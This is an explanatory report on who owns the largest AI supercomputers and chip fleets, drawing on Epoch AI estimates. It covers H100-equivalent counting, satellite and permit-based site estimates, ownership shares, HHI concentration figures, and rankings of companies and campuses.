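# Who owns the largest AI supercomputers, and what ownership predicts

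## What is an AI supercomputer, and what does it mean to own one?

An AI supercomputer is a large group of specialised computer chips, networked at one site to work together on a single job. It is also called a GPU cluster or, more loosely, an AI data center. Companies build the largest ones to train AI models, a long calculation that turns a mass of data into a working model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the leading machine of March 2025, the Colossus system of Elon Musk's company xAI, contained 200,000 AI chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use. By late November 2026 a successor, Colossus 2, had roughly seven times as much computing power, according to the research group Epoch AI's list of sites. The rocket company SpaceX has acquired xAI, and the owner is now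 called SpaceXAI.

Pilz and colleagues count a system as an AI supercomputer if it uses chips suited to AI work, sits on a single contiguous campus, and has at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful AI supercomputer running at the time. This threshold rises quickly, because the performance of the leading machines grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, was the most powerful in 2019. A new copy of it would barely have qualified in March 2025, when Colossus had more than 50 times its performance.

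### The chips and the work they do

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions at the same time. Training or running a model consists mostly of these operations. The most common AI chips are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), which descend from chips made for graphics. By the end of 2025 they made up about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Google designs its own chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit), primarily for its own data centers, and Amazon has a series called Trainium. All three companies rely on other firms to manufacture their designs, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes nearly all AI chips.

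Nvidia's H100, its flagship chip of 2022, cost about $34,000 at release. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. A frontier model is one at or near the best capability of its day. Anyone who wants to stay at the frontier by owning hardware therefore has to keep buying new chips.

Training a leading AI model takes too many operations for one chip, or even a hundred, to finish in a useful amount of time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took around 500 trillion trillion operations. A 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to perform that many, and a single H100 chip running at top speed would need about 8,000 years. 100,000 H100s, roughly the number Epoch AI thinks xAI used, would take about a month at top speed, or several months at the speeds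 that real training runs reach.

Spreading the work across chips is the hard part, because each chip handles a share of the calculation and the chips must combine their results before the next step can begin. This cycle repeats for weeks, and if the links between chips are slow, thousands of expensive chips sit idle. Engineers therefore pack the chips close together. Nvidia's standard cabinet for its Blackwell generation holds 72 GPUs and is a little over two metres tall, and a large machine consists of many such cabinets joined by fast connections. A company can also split a training run across several sites to use spare electricity wherever it is available, but every long-distance link adds a possible point of failure. Before the first gigawatt-scale site opened, Epoch AI expected, without much confidence, that single-site training would remain the norm for about two more years.

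Besides training, the machines are used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, and for research, which includes trying out ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. Research takes more computing power than most accounts of "the cost of training a model" allow for. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only around 10% went on the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. Three companies are a small sample and the error bars are wide, but the share was well below half at all three.

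All this work draws on the same pool of chips. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing capacity in 2025 for research and development and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used only about a twentieth of OpenAI's total that year. Demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce it, according to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A developer short of chips for training could take some away from its customers, but it would lose revenue.

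### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is nearly useless. The usual solution is to convert each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. In this context, "compute" means capacity measured in these H100-equivalents, or H100e.

The conversion uses one property of the chip, its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. "8-bit" refers to how precisely the chip stores each number: coarser numbers make for faster sums, and as far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the H100's peak as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about two quadrillion. (Nvidia's data sheet has a figure twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip over a regular pattern of zeros.) So:

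H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset that attributes the world's AI chips to the companies holding them, uses Google's TPUv7 as an example. One TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed.

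This measures only peak arithmetic speed. It excludes how much memory a chip has, how fast data moves in and out of that memory, and how quickly chips can pass results to one another. Nvidia's H800, for example, is a version of the H100 that the company designed around US export controls on China. Denain and Wu note that it has the same peak speed as the H100 but worse memory and slower connections. One H800 therefore counts as one H100e, even though a developer free to choose would take the H100.

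The gap is wider for inference, where memory and communication matter more. Using an index that includes both, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long, multi-step tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute in the ordinary sense had grown 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists that result under November 2026.

Chips also run below their peak speed in practice. Denain and Wu assumed that chips at the two Chinese developers did useful work at 15% to 35% of their top speed during the main phase of training. They expect the percentage to be lower for research experiments, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Two organisations with equal H100e can therefore get quite different amounts of work done. It seems wise to ignore a difference of 10 or 20% between two companies, but to take a fivefold difference seriously.

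### Cluster, campus and fleet

Google could have the most compute even if SpaceXAI has the largest AI supercomputer, because a company's compute can be spread across many supercomputers.

A cluster is a set of chips with connections fast enough for them to work on one job together. A campus is a group of buildings on one site, which may contain one or more clusters. A fleet is every chip a company owns, across all sites. Most public figures for single machines are campus totals. Epoch AI counts buildings as one AI data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometres apart) and share a hardware owner or a facility operator, whether or not a network connects them. A campus total is therefore an upper limit on the size of any single cluster there.

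Ownership is highly concentrated at the fleet level. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the compute in Epoch AI's ownership data at the end of 2025. The industry calls these five US companies hyperscalers, meaning companies with the largest data-center operations. Google held the most compute, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates at roughly five million H100e.

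The list of the largest campuses looks different. These were the five largest that Epoch AI knew of in late November 2026:

| Campus | Chip owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 |

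Each of the five campuses has a different owner, and the company in first place is not a hyperscaler. Google is not on the list because its chips are spread across more sites. At the end of 2025, its fleet was already about as large as the five campuses combined would be eleven months later.

Neither a fleet total nor a campus total is enough by itself to measure capacity for training. It is hard to infer from a fleet total how many chips could work on one job. A campus total leaves out research, which can happen away from the site of the final run and accounts for most of the spending on Denain and Wu's figures. Much of a fleet is also used for other work. Hyperscalers rent chips to outside customers, and Google and Meta use a great many to choose which advertisements and posts people see.

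### The parties behind one machine

Two of the campuses in the table are named after a company that does not own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, some from hyperscalers and some from neoclouds, which are younger companies, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, meaning organisations that train frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) has estimates for these two and for Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The leading Chinese developers also fit its definition, but its first estimates cover only American ones.

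The categories overlap a lot. Google and Meta are hyperscalers that each contain a frontier developer. Meta has no cloud business and has signed deals to rent chips from Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft gets some chips from neoclouds and rents them to its own customers.

A single AI supercomputer may involve half a dozen parties. One company buys the chips, and often another owns the building. A utility or an on-site power plant supplies the electricity, and an operator runs the site. Lenders or outside investors put up much of the money, and a tenant uses the computing power.

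In a hypothetical case, a cloud company called Alder borrows $300 million from a bank and buys 10,000 chips, which it pledges to the bank as security. It installs them in a building leased from a property company, Birch, and hires a contractor to run the site. Alder then rents every chip to an AI developer, Cedar, for five years. Cedar trains its models there and publicly calls the system "our supercomputer".

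Who owns the machine depends on what "own" means. Birch owns the building. Alder owns the chips, but the bank can take them if Alder stops paying. An engineer on the site may well say, also correctly, that the machine is Cedar's, because Cedar chooses everything that runs on it.

Which party matters depends on the question. If the price of used chips collapses, Alder takes the loss, and the bank may share it. Cedar decides which models to train in the building next year. In the sixth year, after the rental contract has ended, Alder again decides how the chips are used, but by then they are probably too old for frontier training.

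Epoch AI would list these chips under Alder, because its dataset attributes cloud compute to the cloud company rather than to the developer using it. Epoch AI doesn't apply strict legal or financial criteria, and it warns that outside investors may jointly own some of the compute it lists under one company. Its separate records of individual sites distinguish more of the parties involved. In these records, the owner is whoever owns the AI hardware, even if another company owns or operates the facility. For Stargate Abilene, in Texas, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner, OpenAI as the user, and SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle as financial backers. These roles can also change over time. xAI built the first Colossus for its own use, but Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user.

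The distinction between owning and using a supercomputer matters most if the companies that own the chips ever stop serving their competitors. Google could keep using its own machines, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have to find others once their contracts ended or the owners broke them. But an owner also needs people who know how to train a frontier model, and Epoch AI judges the in-house laboratories of Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest owners, to be much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. The developers that rent already have researchers and customers, and their contracts may be costly for an owner to break. Whether ownership or use better predicts who could go on training frontier models depends on how well those contracts would hold and how quickly an owner without a leading laboratory could build one.

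## How do researchers find out who owns the machines?

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own, so researchers have to estimate the number. They can look for the machines, work out how many chips each one contains and record who owns it. Or they can start from the number of chips that manufacturers have sold and work out who bought them. The first method shows where each machine is and when it opened, but misses machines that outsiders haven't noticed. The second covers nearly all the chips but doesn't show where they are or whether they have been switched on. The five hyperscalers' 71% share comes from the second method.

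### Finding machines in public reports

The Top500, a supercomputer ranking that began in 1993, was for a long time the closest thing to a public register. Pilz and colleagues explain why it is a poor guide to AI supercomputers. Entry is voluntary, and a cloud company has little reason to interrupt paying work to run the qualifying test. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022. The test also measures 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than AI needs. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar scores on it, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic because Fugaku has no GPUs.

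Research firms sell fuller data. SemiAnalysis, for example, sells a model that tracks 5,000 facilities worldwide, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026). But these firms usually keep their sources and methods private, so their numbers are hard for others to check.

Pilz and colleagues built their own list of AI supercomputers. They searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", one 12-day window at a time, from January 2019 to early 2025, and ran further searches country by country. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages. A language model extracted the names and chip counts of about 2,500 possible systems, which the researchers checked by hand. They added systems from the Top500, papers about trained models and other lists. Two Chinese-language analysts also searched for machines in China and Hong Kong.

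For each system, the researchers recorded the type and number of chips, the date it first ran, its performance, its owner and its location, where they could find them. Epoch AI's *Data on GPU clusters* (2025), the published dataset, also includes estimates of cost and power draw. It lists whether each system is running, planned or closed, and how likely it is to exist roughly as described.

The full list had 825 entries. The researchers dropped 99, mostly because they had less than 1% of the leading machine's performance. They also removed 92 possible duplicates, 36 entries that might not have been single clusters, 15 doubtful ones and 113 that were not yet complete. That left 470 systems, 389 of which had opened since the start of 2019.

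Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. This low coverage is more of a problem because it was uneven. They found about 43% of Meta's chips, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of those in Amazon's cloud and none of Apple's. They found between 20% and 37% of all the H100s and closely related H200s that Nvidia had made, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs (95,000 of more than four million). Nvidia sells to many customers and gains from publicity about their projects, whereas Google used its TPUs in its own data centers and had little reason to publicise more than a few.

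A ranking of companies based on this dataset would put Google, the largest owner, much too low, and Pilz and colleagues did not publish one. Their analysis of how compute was distributed covered only the split between the public and private sectors and between countries, where they thought the results were reliable despite the gaps. Even there, the public share is probably too high, because governments are more open about their machines than companies are. The sample is also so small that adding one large system could noticeably change the shares.

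Epoch AI has since deprecated the dataset and now directs readers to its AI Data Centers database instead. It last updated the old dataset in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Measuring sites from satellite images

The newer database has far fewer entries but more evidence for each. It began in November 2025 with 13 large sites in the United States, which held about 15% of all the compute that manufacturers had delivered, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By late November 2026 it covered 96 sites, whose computing equipment could draw a total of 15.1 gigawatts.

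Epoch AI estimated that the sites it tracks held 46% of the world's operating compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It compares those sites with its estimate of all chips sold, because a count of sites alone can't show how many are missing. The sites are mostly American and mostly opened in 2024 or later, although Epoch AI accepts smaller ones abroad to widen its coverage.

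Its researchers usually hear of a site from a company announcement, a news story or another database, then look for it in satellite images. They tell an AI data center from a warehouse by its cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators, and a nearby electrical substation. They can sometimes identify the owner from the building's design. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of newly cleared land there and identified the buildings as Amazon's because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

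Permits contain details that photographs don't show. A data center normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and may also include blueprints, the number of buildings planned and the name of the facility's owner.

The researchers then work from heat to power to chips. Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Epoch AI has a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans. Then:

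IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overheads for the server and the rest of the computing equipment)

"IT power" is the electricity used by the computing equipment alone, and the cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed almost exactly the same capacity. Researchers can then estimate the number of chips from the IT power. Each Nvidia B200 needs about 2,080 watts, including its share of other equipment, so a site with 100 megawatts of IT power that used only B200s would hold about 48,000 of them, or roughly 120,000 H100e.

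Most estimates of IT power are less exact than the one for Omaha. Epoch AI expects 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't work on them. The best protection is to have several sources. For Stargate Abilene, the researchers had six estimates, from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

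Ownership is harder to establish than size because photographs don't show who paid for the racks, and rental agreements between hyperscalers and developers are often secret. The researchers rely on permits, company statements and news reports, and this evidence is sometimes unclear. They also usually can't see which chips are inside, so they assume the types that, according to the chip count, the owner was buying about a quarter earlier. Some of the chip count comes from the site data. Epoch AI uses only the independent parts of each dataset to avoid circular reasoning, but agreement between the two is still weaker evidence than it would be if the datasets were fully independent.

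### Dividing up the chips that manufacturers sold

Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Owners dataset in April 2026. To build it, Epoch starts with its estimates of total chip sales, which come mainly from manufacturers' revenue and average chip prices, and then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia's chips are the hardest to divide because they make up most of the world's compute and go to a wide range of customers.

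Nvidia doesn't publish how much each customer buys, but on its earnings calls it often gives the share of data-center revenue that comes from a group of them. For most of 2025 it attributed about 50% to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Meta has no cloud business, so its purchases would not be included in that share. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia changed the group to "hyperscalers", said there were five of them, and put their share at slightly over 50%.

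To divide the total among the companies, Epoch AI turned to financial analysts and research firms. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's revenue up to January 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated purchases in chips: 485,000 for Microsoft in 2024, for example, and 224,000 for Meta. The two sets of estimates roughly agree. Epoch AI averaged them and divided by 0.88, because data centers brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue and the hyperscalers presumably bought little else. It then adjusted the results for 2025:

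| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-center revenue, 2024 | Same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI adjusted the analysts' shares because those for Microsoft, Amazon and Google added up to only 37%. Oracle's share was smaller than Amazon's or Google's, so the four cloud companies together had less than 45%, but Nvidia's own figure for 2025 was about 50%. Epoch AI gave part of the difference to Oracle, whose capital spending had roughly tripled in a year, and part to Amazon and Google.

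Meta's capital spending was another reason to raise its estimated share of Nvidia's data-center revenue. If that share had still been 11% in 2025, Nvidia equipment would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024, which seems unlikely for a company expanding its AI work so fast. With a share of 13% or 14%, Nvidia equipment makes up a slightly larger part than in 2024. This is only a check on plausibility, since companies don't report how much of their capital spending goes to AI chips. The check is even weaker for Google and Amazon because they spend heavily on their own chips, and Amazon's capital spending also includes warehouses.

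The next step is to turn shares of revenue into shares of chips. Large buyers pay less per chip, so each dollar buys them more. If h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount, they get more chips than the average price would imply, by a factor of:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

SemiAnalysis reports a discount of 5–10%. With h at about 50%, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

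The researchers account for uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. They repeat the calculation many times, each time drawing the number of chips, their computing power and each buyer's share at random from plausible ranges. They publish the median result and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

Two companies' estimated ranges can overlap even when one company certainly owns more. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 10 and 14 million H100e, and one company is known to have bought 20% of them and another 15%. The larger buyer has 2.0 to 2.8 million and the smaller has 1.5 to 2.1 million. The larger buyer is ahead whatever the total is, because both companies' numbers are fixed shares of it.

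Epoch AI counts the chips of two Nvidia customers differently. For SpaceXAI, it adds up the capacity of the two Colossus campuses. For CoreWeave, it uses the company's filings, which show that it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or about 1,472 watts per chip. In 2025 CoreWeave reported only its power capacity, so the researchers converted each quarter's new megawatts into chips, assuming that the company bought roughly the mix Nvidia was selling. They checked the result against CoreWeave's revenue, which they had not used in the estimate. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. The researchers can't do the same check for the hyperscalers, because their AI chips are part of much larger businesses.

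The other manufacturers' chips are easier to assign to owners, though the assignments aren't always more certain. Epoch AI credits every TPU up to the end of 2025 to Google, and every Trainium chip to Amazon. It assigns Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese companies as a group, and assumes Huawei sold all the chips it made. For AMD's chips, Epoch AI relies largely on a single set of Omdia estimates for 2024, so the ranges are wide. Meta's share of AMD's main models in 2025, for example, could be from 30% to 60%. The dataset excludes the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although Epoch AI notes that there are far fewer of these than of Google's or Amazon's chips.

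Counting every TPU as Google's won't work for 2026. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, Google's design partner, in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own between 10% and 20% of the TPUs produced in 2026 if deliveries go to plan.

### Who gets the credit for a chip

Some results depend more on definitions than on measurement. Because Epoch AI wants to show which companies control AI compute, it credits rented chips, such as Alder's, to the cloud company, and jointly owned chips to the technology company rather than its investors. SpaceXAI, for instance, receives full credit for Colossus 2, which it owns jointly with investors.

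Both rules treat the company that holds and runs the chips as the owner, rather than the tenant in one case and the financiers in the other. The dataset is therefore reasonable evidence about who could physically redirect a machine, but poor evidence about who would lose money if the machine stood idle. Epoch AI advises against using the dataset to value companies' assets.

The default figures do not show smuggled chips separately, but readers can add them to the chart as their own category. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. Its median estimate for the Nvidia compute that Chinese customers bought officially since 2022 is only 400,000 H100e, so the smuggled compute may well exceed the legal compute. The world total presumably already includes the smuggled chips under "Other",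 since Nvidia did sell them to someone. Showing them separately would barely change the hyperscalers' share, because Epoch AI assumes that they came through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia.

A chip that has been sold may also not be running yet. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that builds servers. That firm has to assemble and ship the server, and the final buyer has to install it. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it took weeks. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if chips take one quarter to start work, or about 12 million if they take two.

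The delay between a chip's sale and its first use matters most when comparing a developer's compute with the world's. A developer running one million H100e has 5% of all the compute sold, but more than 8% of the compute running if the delay is two quarters. The hyperscalers' share of ownership would hardly change if the delay were the same for every owner.

However, the dataset's totals for different owners aren't directly comparable. The hyperscalers' totals come from chip sales, while SpaceXAI's come mostly from capacity already in operation, so SpaceXAI looks smaller by comparison than it should. For CoreWeave, Epoch AI corrected the problem by adding about 79,000 GPUs that the company had probably bought but not yet installed. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts Nvidia chips by owner or operator, avoids the problem by listing deployed chips,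 chips being installed and announced chips separately.

### Why the shares changed, and which errors matter most

Epoch AI first put the five hyperscalers' share for the end of 2025 at over 60%, then at about two-thirds in April 2026, and now at 71%. These figures are all for the same date, so new purchases don't explain the differences. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the ownership data, the researchers had counted about one million H100e twice because they failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. They corrected this on April 15, 2026.

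The arithmetic is consistent with the correction. If the five held 71% of 20 million H100e, they had 14.2 million, and adding a million nonexistent chips to the total reduces their share to 68%. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), now gives the share as "over 70%", so a lower figure in an older article probably comes from the uncorrected data.

Earlier revisions to the sales estimates were larger for the companies concerned. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for chip sales records that in March 2026 the researchers cut their estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. They had extrapolated from one large Amazon project, then found figures that Amazon had disclosed. In January they had raised their estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, but the number of chips by only about 5%, because experts told them that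 Google had moved to newer models faster than they had assumed. Both changes predate the ownership dataset, but they show how much one company's estimated total can change when researchers get better information.

Such errors affect the companies' ranking more than their combined share. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100e, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. At the bottom of the range, Google's total compute would be close to a sixth lower, but the five hyperscalers would still have about 70% of the world's compute.

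The combined share is more sensitive to what Nvidia means by "large cloud service providers". If the phrase had included Meta all along, the five companies would have bought about 50% of Nvidia's data-center products in 2025, instead of nearly 60%. Nvidia chips account for about two-thirds of the world's compute, so if the five's share of all Nvidia chips were lower by the same amount, their share of total compute would fall from 71% to around 64%.

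The analysts' estimates don't settle whether Nvidia's earlier figures include Meta. For 2024 the estimates add up to about 42% without Meta and 53% with it, while Nvidia reported 45% and 50% for the quarters ending in July 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's reading, that the figures exclude Meta, still seems better. Meta doesn't sell cloud services, and when Nvidia reported "slightly over 50%" for all five companies in January 2026, it also said that its other customers had led the growth. That would be odd if the earlier 50% had included Meta. Even if Epoch AI is wrong, five companies still own nearly two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

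By December 2026, the age of the figures may matter more than any of these errors. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about half the TPU compute Google owned at the end of 2025, and some of the new chips may belong to Anthropic.

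## Which companies own the most computing power?

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon together owned more than half. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share grew from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Its estimates of each company's total compute end at that point, but its records of individual sites give some idea of what changed in 2026.

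The table below divides Epoch AI's estimate of all the compute sold, 20.2 million H100e, among the companies it tracks separately. The totals for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle are rounded figures from *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), a Network World news report on Epoch AI's data. The report gives Oracle "just over 1 million", and the table uses 1.1 million because that brings the five companies' combined share to 71%.

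| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5,000,000 | 24.8 | 615 |
| Microsoft | 3,500,000 | 17.3 | 299 |
| Amazon | 2,500,000 | 12.4 | 154 |
| Meta | 2,250,000 | 11.1 | 123 |
| Oracle | 1,100,000 | 5.4 | 29 |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4.2 | 18 |
| SpaceXAI | 550,000 | 2.7 | 7 |
| Everyone else | about 4,400,000 | about 22 | unknown |

Network World published its report before Epoch AI corrected its double counting of Oracle's chips, but the correction changed only the "Other" category, so the company totals should still hold. Network World also reports that Amazon gets about half of its compute from AMD. This looks like a mistake, because Epoch AI knows of no major AMD purchases by Amazon and counts only Nvidia's chips and Amazon's own in Amazon's total.

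Google's lead is fairly certain. Even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for its TPUs, Google would have about 4.2 million H100e, well ahead of Microsoft's 3.5 million. The order of Amazon and Meta is much less certain, because the 10% gap between them is smaller than the likely error in either figure. CoreWeave's total has a 90% range of 811,000 to 866,000 and includes chips it had bought but not installed. Without those, it had about 781,000, still more than SpaceXAI.

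The last row covers many owners. Chinese companies together have just over 5% of the world's compute. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025, or 0.6%. Dozens of smaller neoclouds probably own most of the remaining Nvidia chips, and none seems to be close to CoreWeave in size. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined.

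### How concentrated is ownership?

Economists have two standard ways to summarise shares like these. The concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest few owners. For the largest four it is:

CR4 = 24.8 + 17.3 + 12.4 + 11.1 = 65.6%

Oracle's 5.4% brings the combined share of the five largest owners to 71%. This total doesn't show how evenly computing power is divided among them. It would also be 71% if Google had 67% and the other four had 1% each.

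The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) does distinguish between those cases. It is the sum of every owner's squared percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large owners extra weight. A single owner with everything would score 10,000, and ten equal owners would score 1,000. The seven companies in the table contribute:

615 + 299 + 154 + 123 + 29 + 18 + 7 = 1,245

The unassigned 22% can only raise the HHI. If thousands of tiny owners hold it, it adds almost nothing, and the HHI is about 1,245. If one owner held all of it, it would add 22², or 484, for a total of 1,729, but an owner that size would be larger than Microsoft and would already be known. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia compute, so it is more reasonable to assume that nobody in the group has more than CoreWeave's 4.2%. The most concentrated arrangement is then five owners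 with 4.2% each and one with the last 1%, which adds about 89 points. On that assumption, the HHI is between 1,245 and 1,334, about the same as for eight owners of equal size.

The uncertainty about Google's TPUs matters about as much as the unassigned chips do. The seven companies' contribution is about 1,150 at the low end of Epoch AI's range for TPUs and about 1,320 at the high end.

The 2023 Merger Guidelines from the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. They presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the market above that level and raises the index by more than 100 points. The HHI for AI compute is well below 1,800. The 2010 guidelines would even have classed the market as unconcentrated, because its HHI is below 1,500.

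I̶t would be a mistake to find this very reassuring.

The agencies chose their thresholds to judge whether a merger would weaken competition among sellers, and chip ownership isn't a market in that sense. Meta doesn't rent out its chips and Google reserves many of its own for internal use, so shares of the cloud market differ from shares of chips owned. Technology analyst Carmi Levy told Network World that hyperscalers can influence "pricing, terms, and availability" when customers have nowhere else to go. An HHI for owned chips can't measure how often that happens.

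The HHI also doesn't count how many owners have enough compute for a particular purpose. If staying at the frontier took 10% of the world's compute, four companies in the table would have enough. If twenty companies had 5% each, the HHI would be only 500, but none of them would have enough. The index also treats the owners as independent, although all seven named here are American companies subject to the same government.

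### The largest sites

The next table covers the five largest operating sites and three that should be among the largest once they are finished. Epoch AI estimated the current figures in late November 2026. The planned figures are from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and the year is when the site is expected to be finished. A dash means the site was outside the top five on that measure.

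| Site | Chip owner | Main users | IT power now (MW) | H100e now | Planned IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,531 (2027) |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | – |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,925 (2028) |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | – |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | – |
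| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | – | – | 2,263 (2028) |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | – | – | 1,750 (2028) |
| Hyperion | Meta | Meta | – | – | 1,632 (2028) |

Sites rank differently by power than by compute because some chips do more computation per watt. New Carlisle has about a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute. Amazon equips its sites, including New Carlisle, with Trainium chips, whereas Abilene has Nvidia's newer B300s.

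Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* (2026), a separate count based on permits and satellite images, ranks the same two sites highest by power. In early November it listed Colossus 2 at 1,836 megawatts and New Carlisle at 1,101, including cooling and other equipment. The two trackers differ far more on future capacity. Cleanview lists 6,500 megawatts for Hyperion at full build-out, four times Epoch AI's figure for 2028. Cooling explains only a small part of that difference, and the rest is presumably later phases of construction.

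Planned compute is even harder to estimate, because it depends on chips that the owner may not have bought yet. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids, a large site under construction in Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e (*AI data centers updates*, 2026). Epoch AI also named Meta as the owner, but marked this as speculative.

Compute is much less concentrated by site than by company. At the end of 2025, the five largest sites that Epoch AI knew of had about 1.65 million H100e, roughly a tenth of the approximately 16 million then running. The five largest fleets had 71% of all compute sold. The largest sites and the largest fleets also had different owners. SpaceXAI had less than 3% of the world's compute but two of the five largest sites, because it had put nearly all its chips in and around Memphis. Google had none of the five. The largest of the 17 Google-used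 sites that Epoch AI tracks had about 210,000 H100e at the end of 2025. By late November 2026, Google's site at Pryor, Oklahoma, had reached 637,000 H100e, still less than half as many as Colossus 2.

### How often the lead changes

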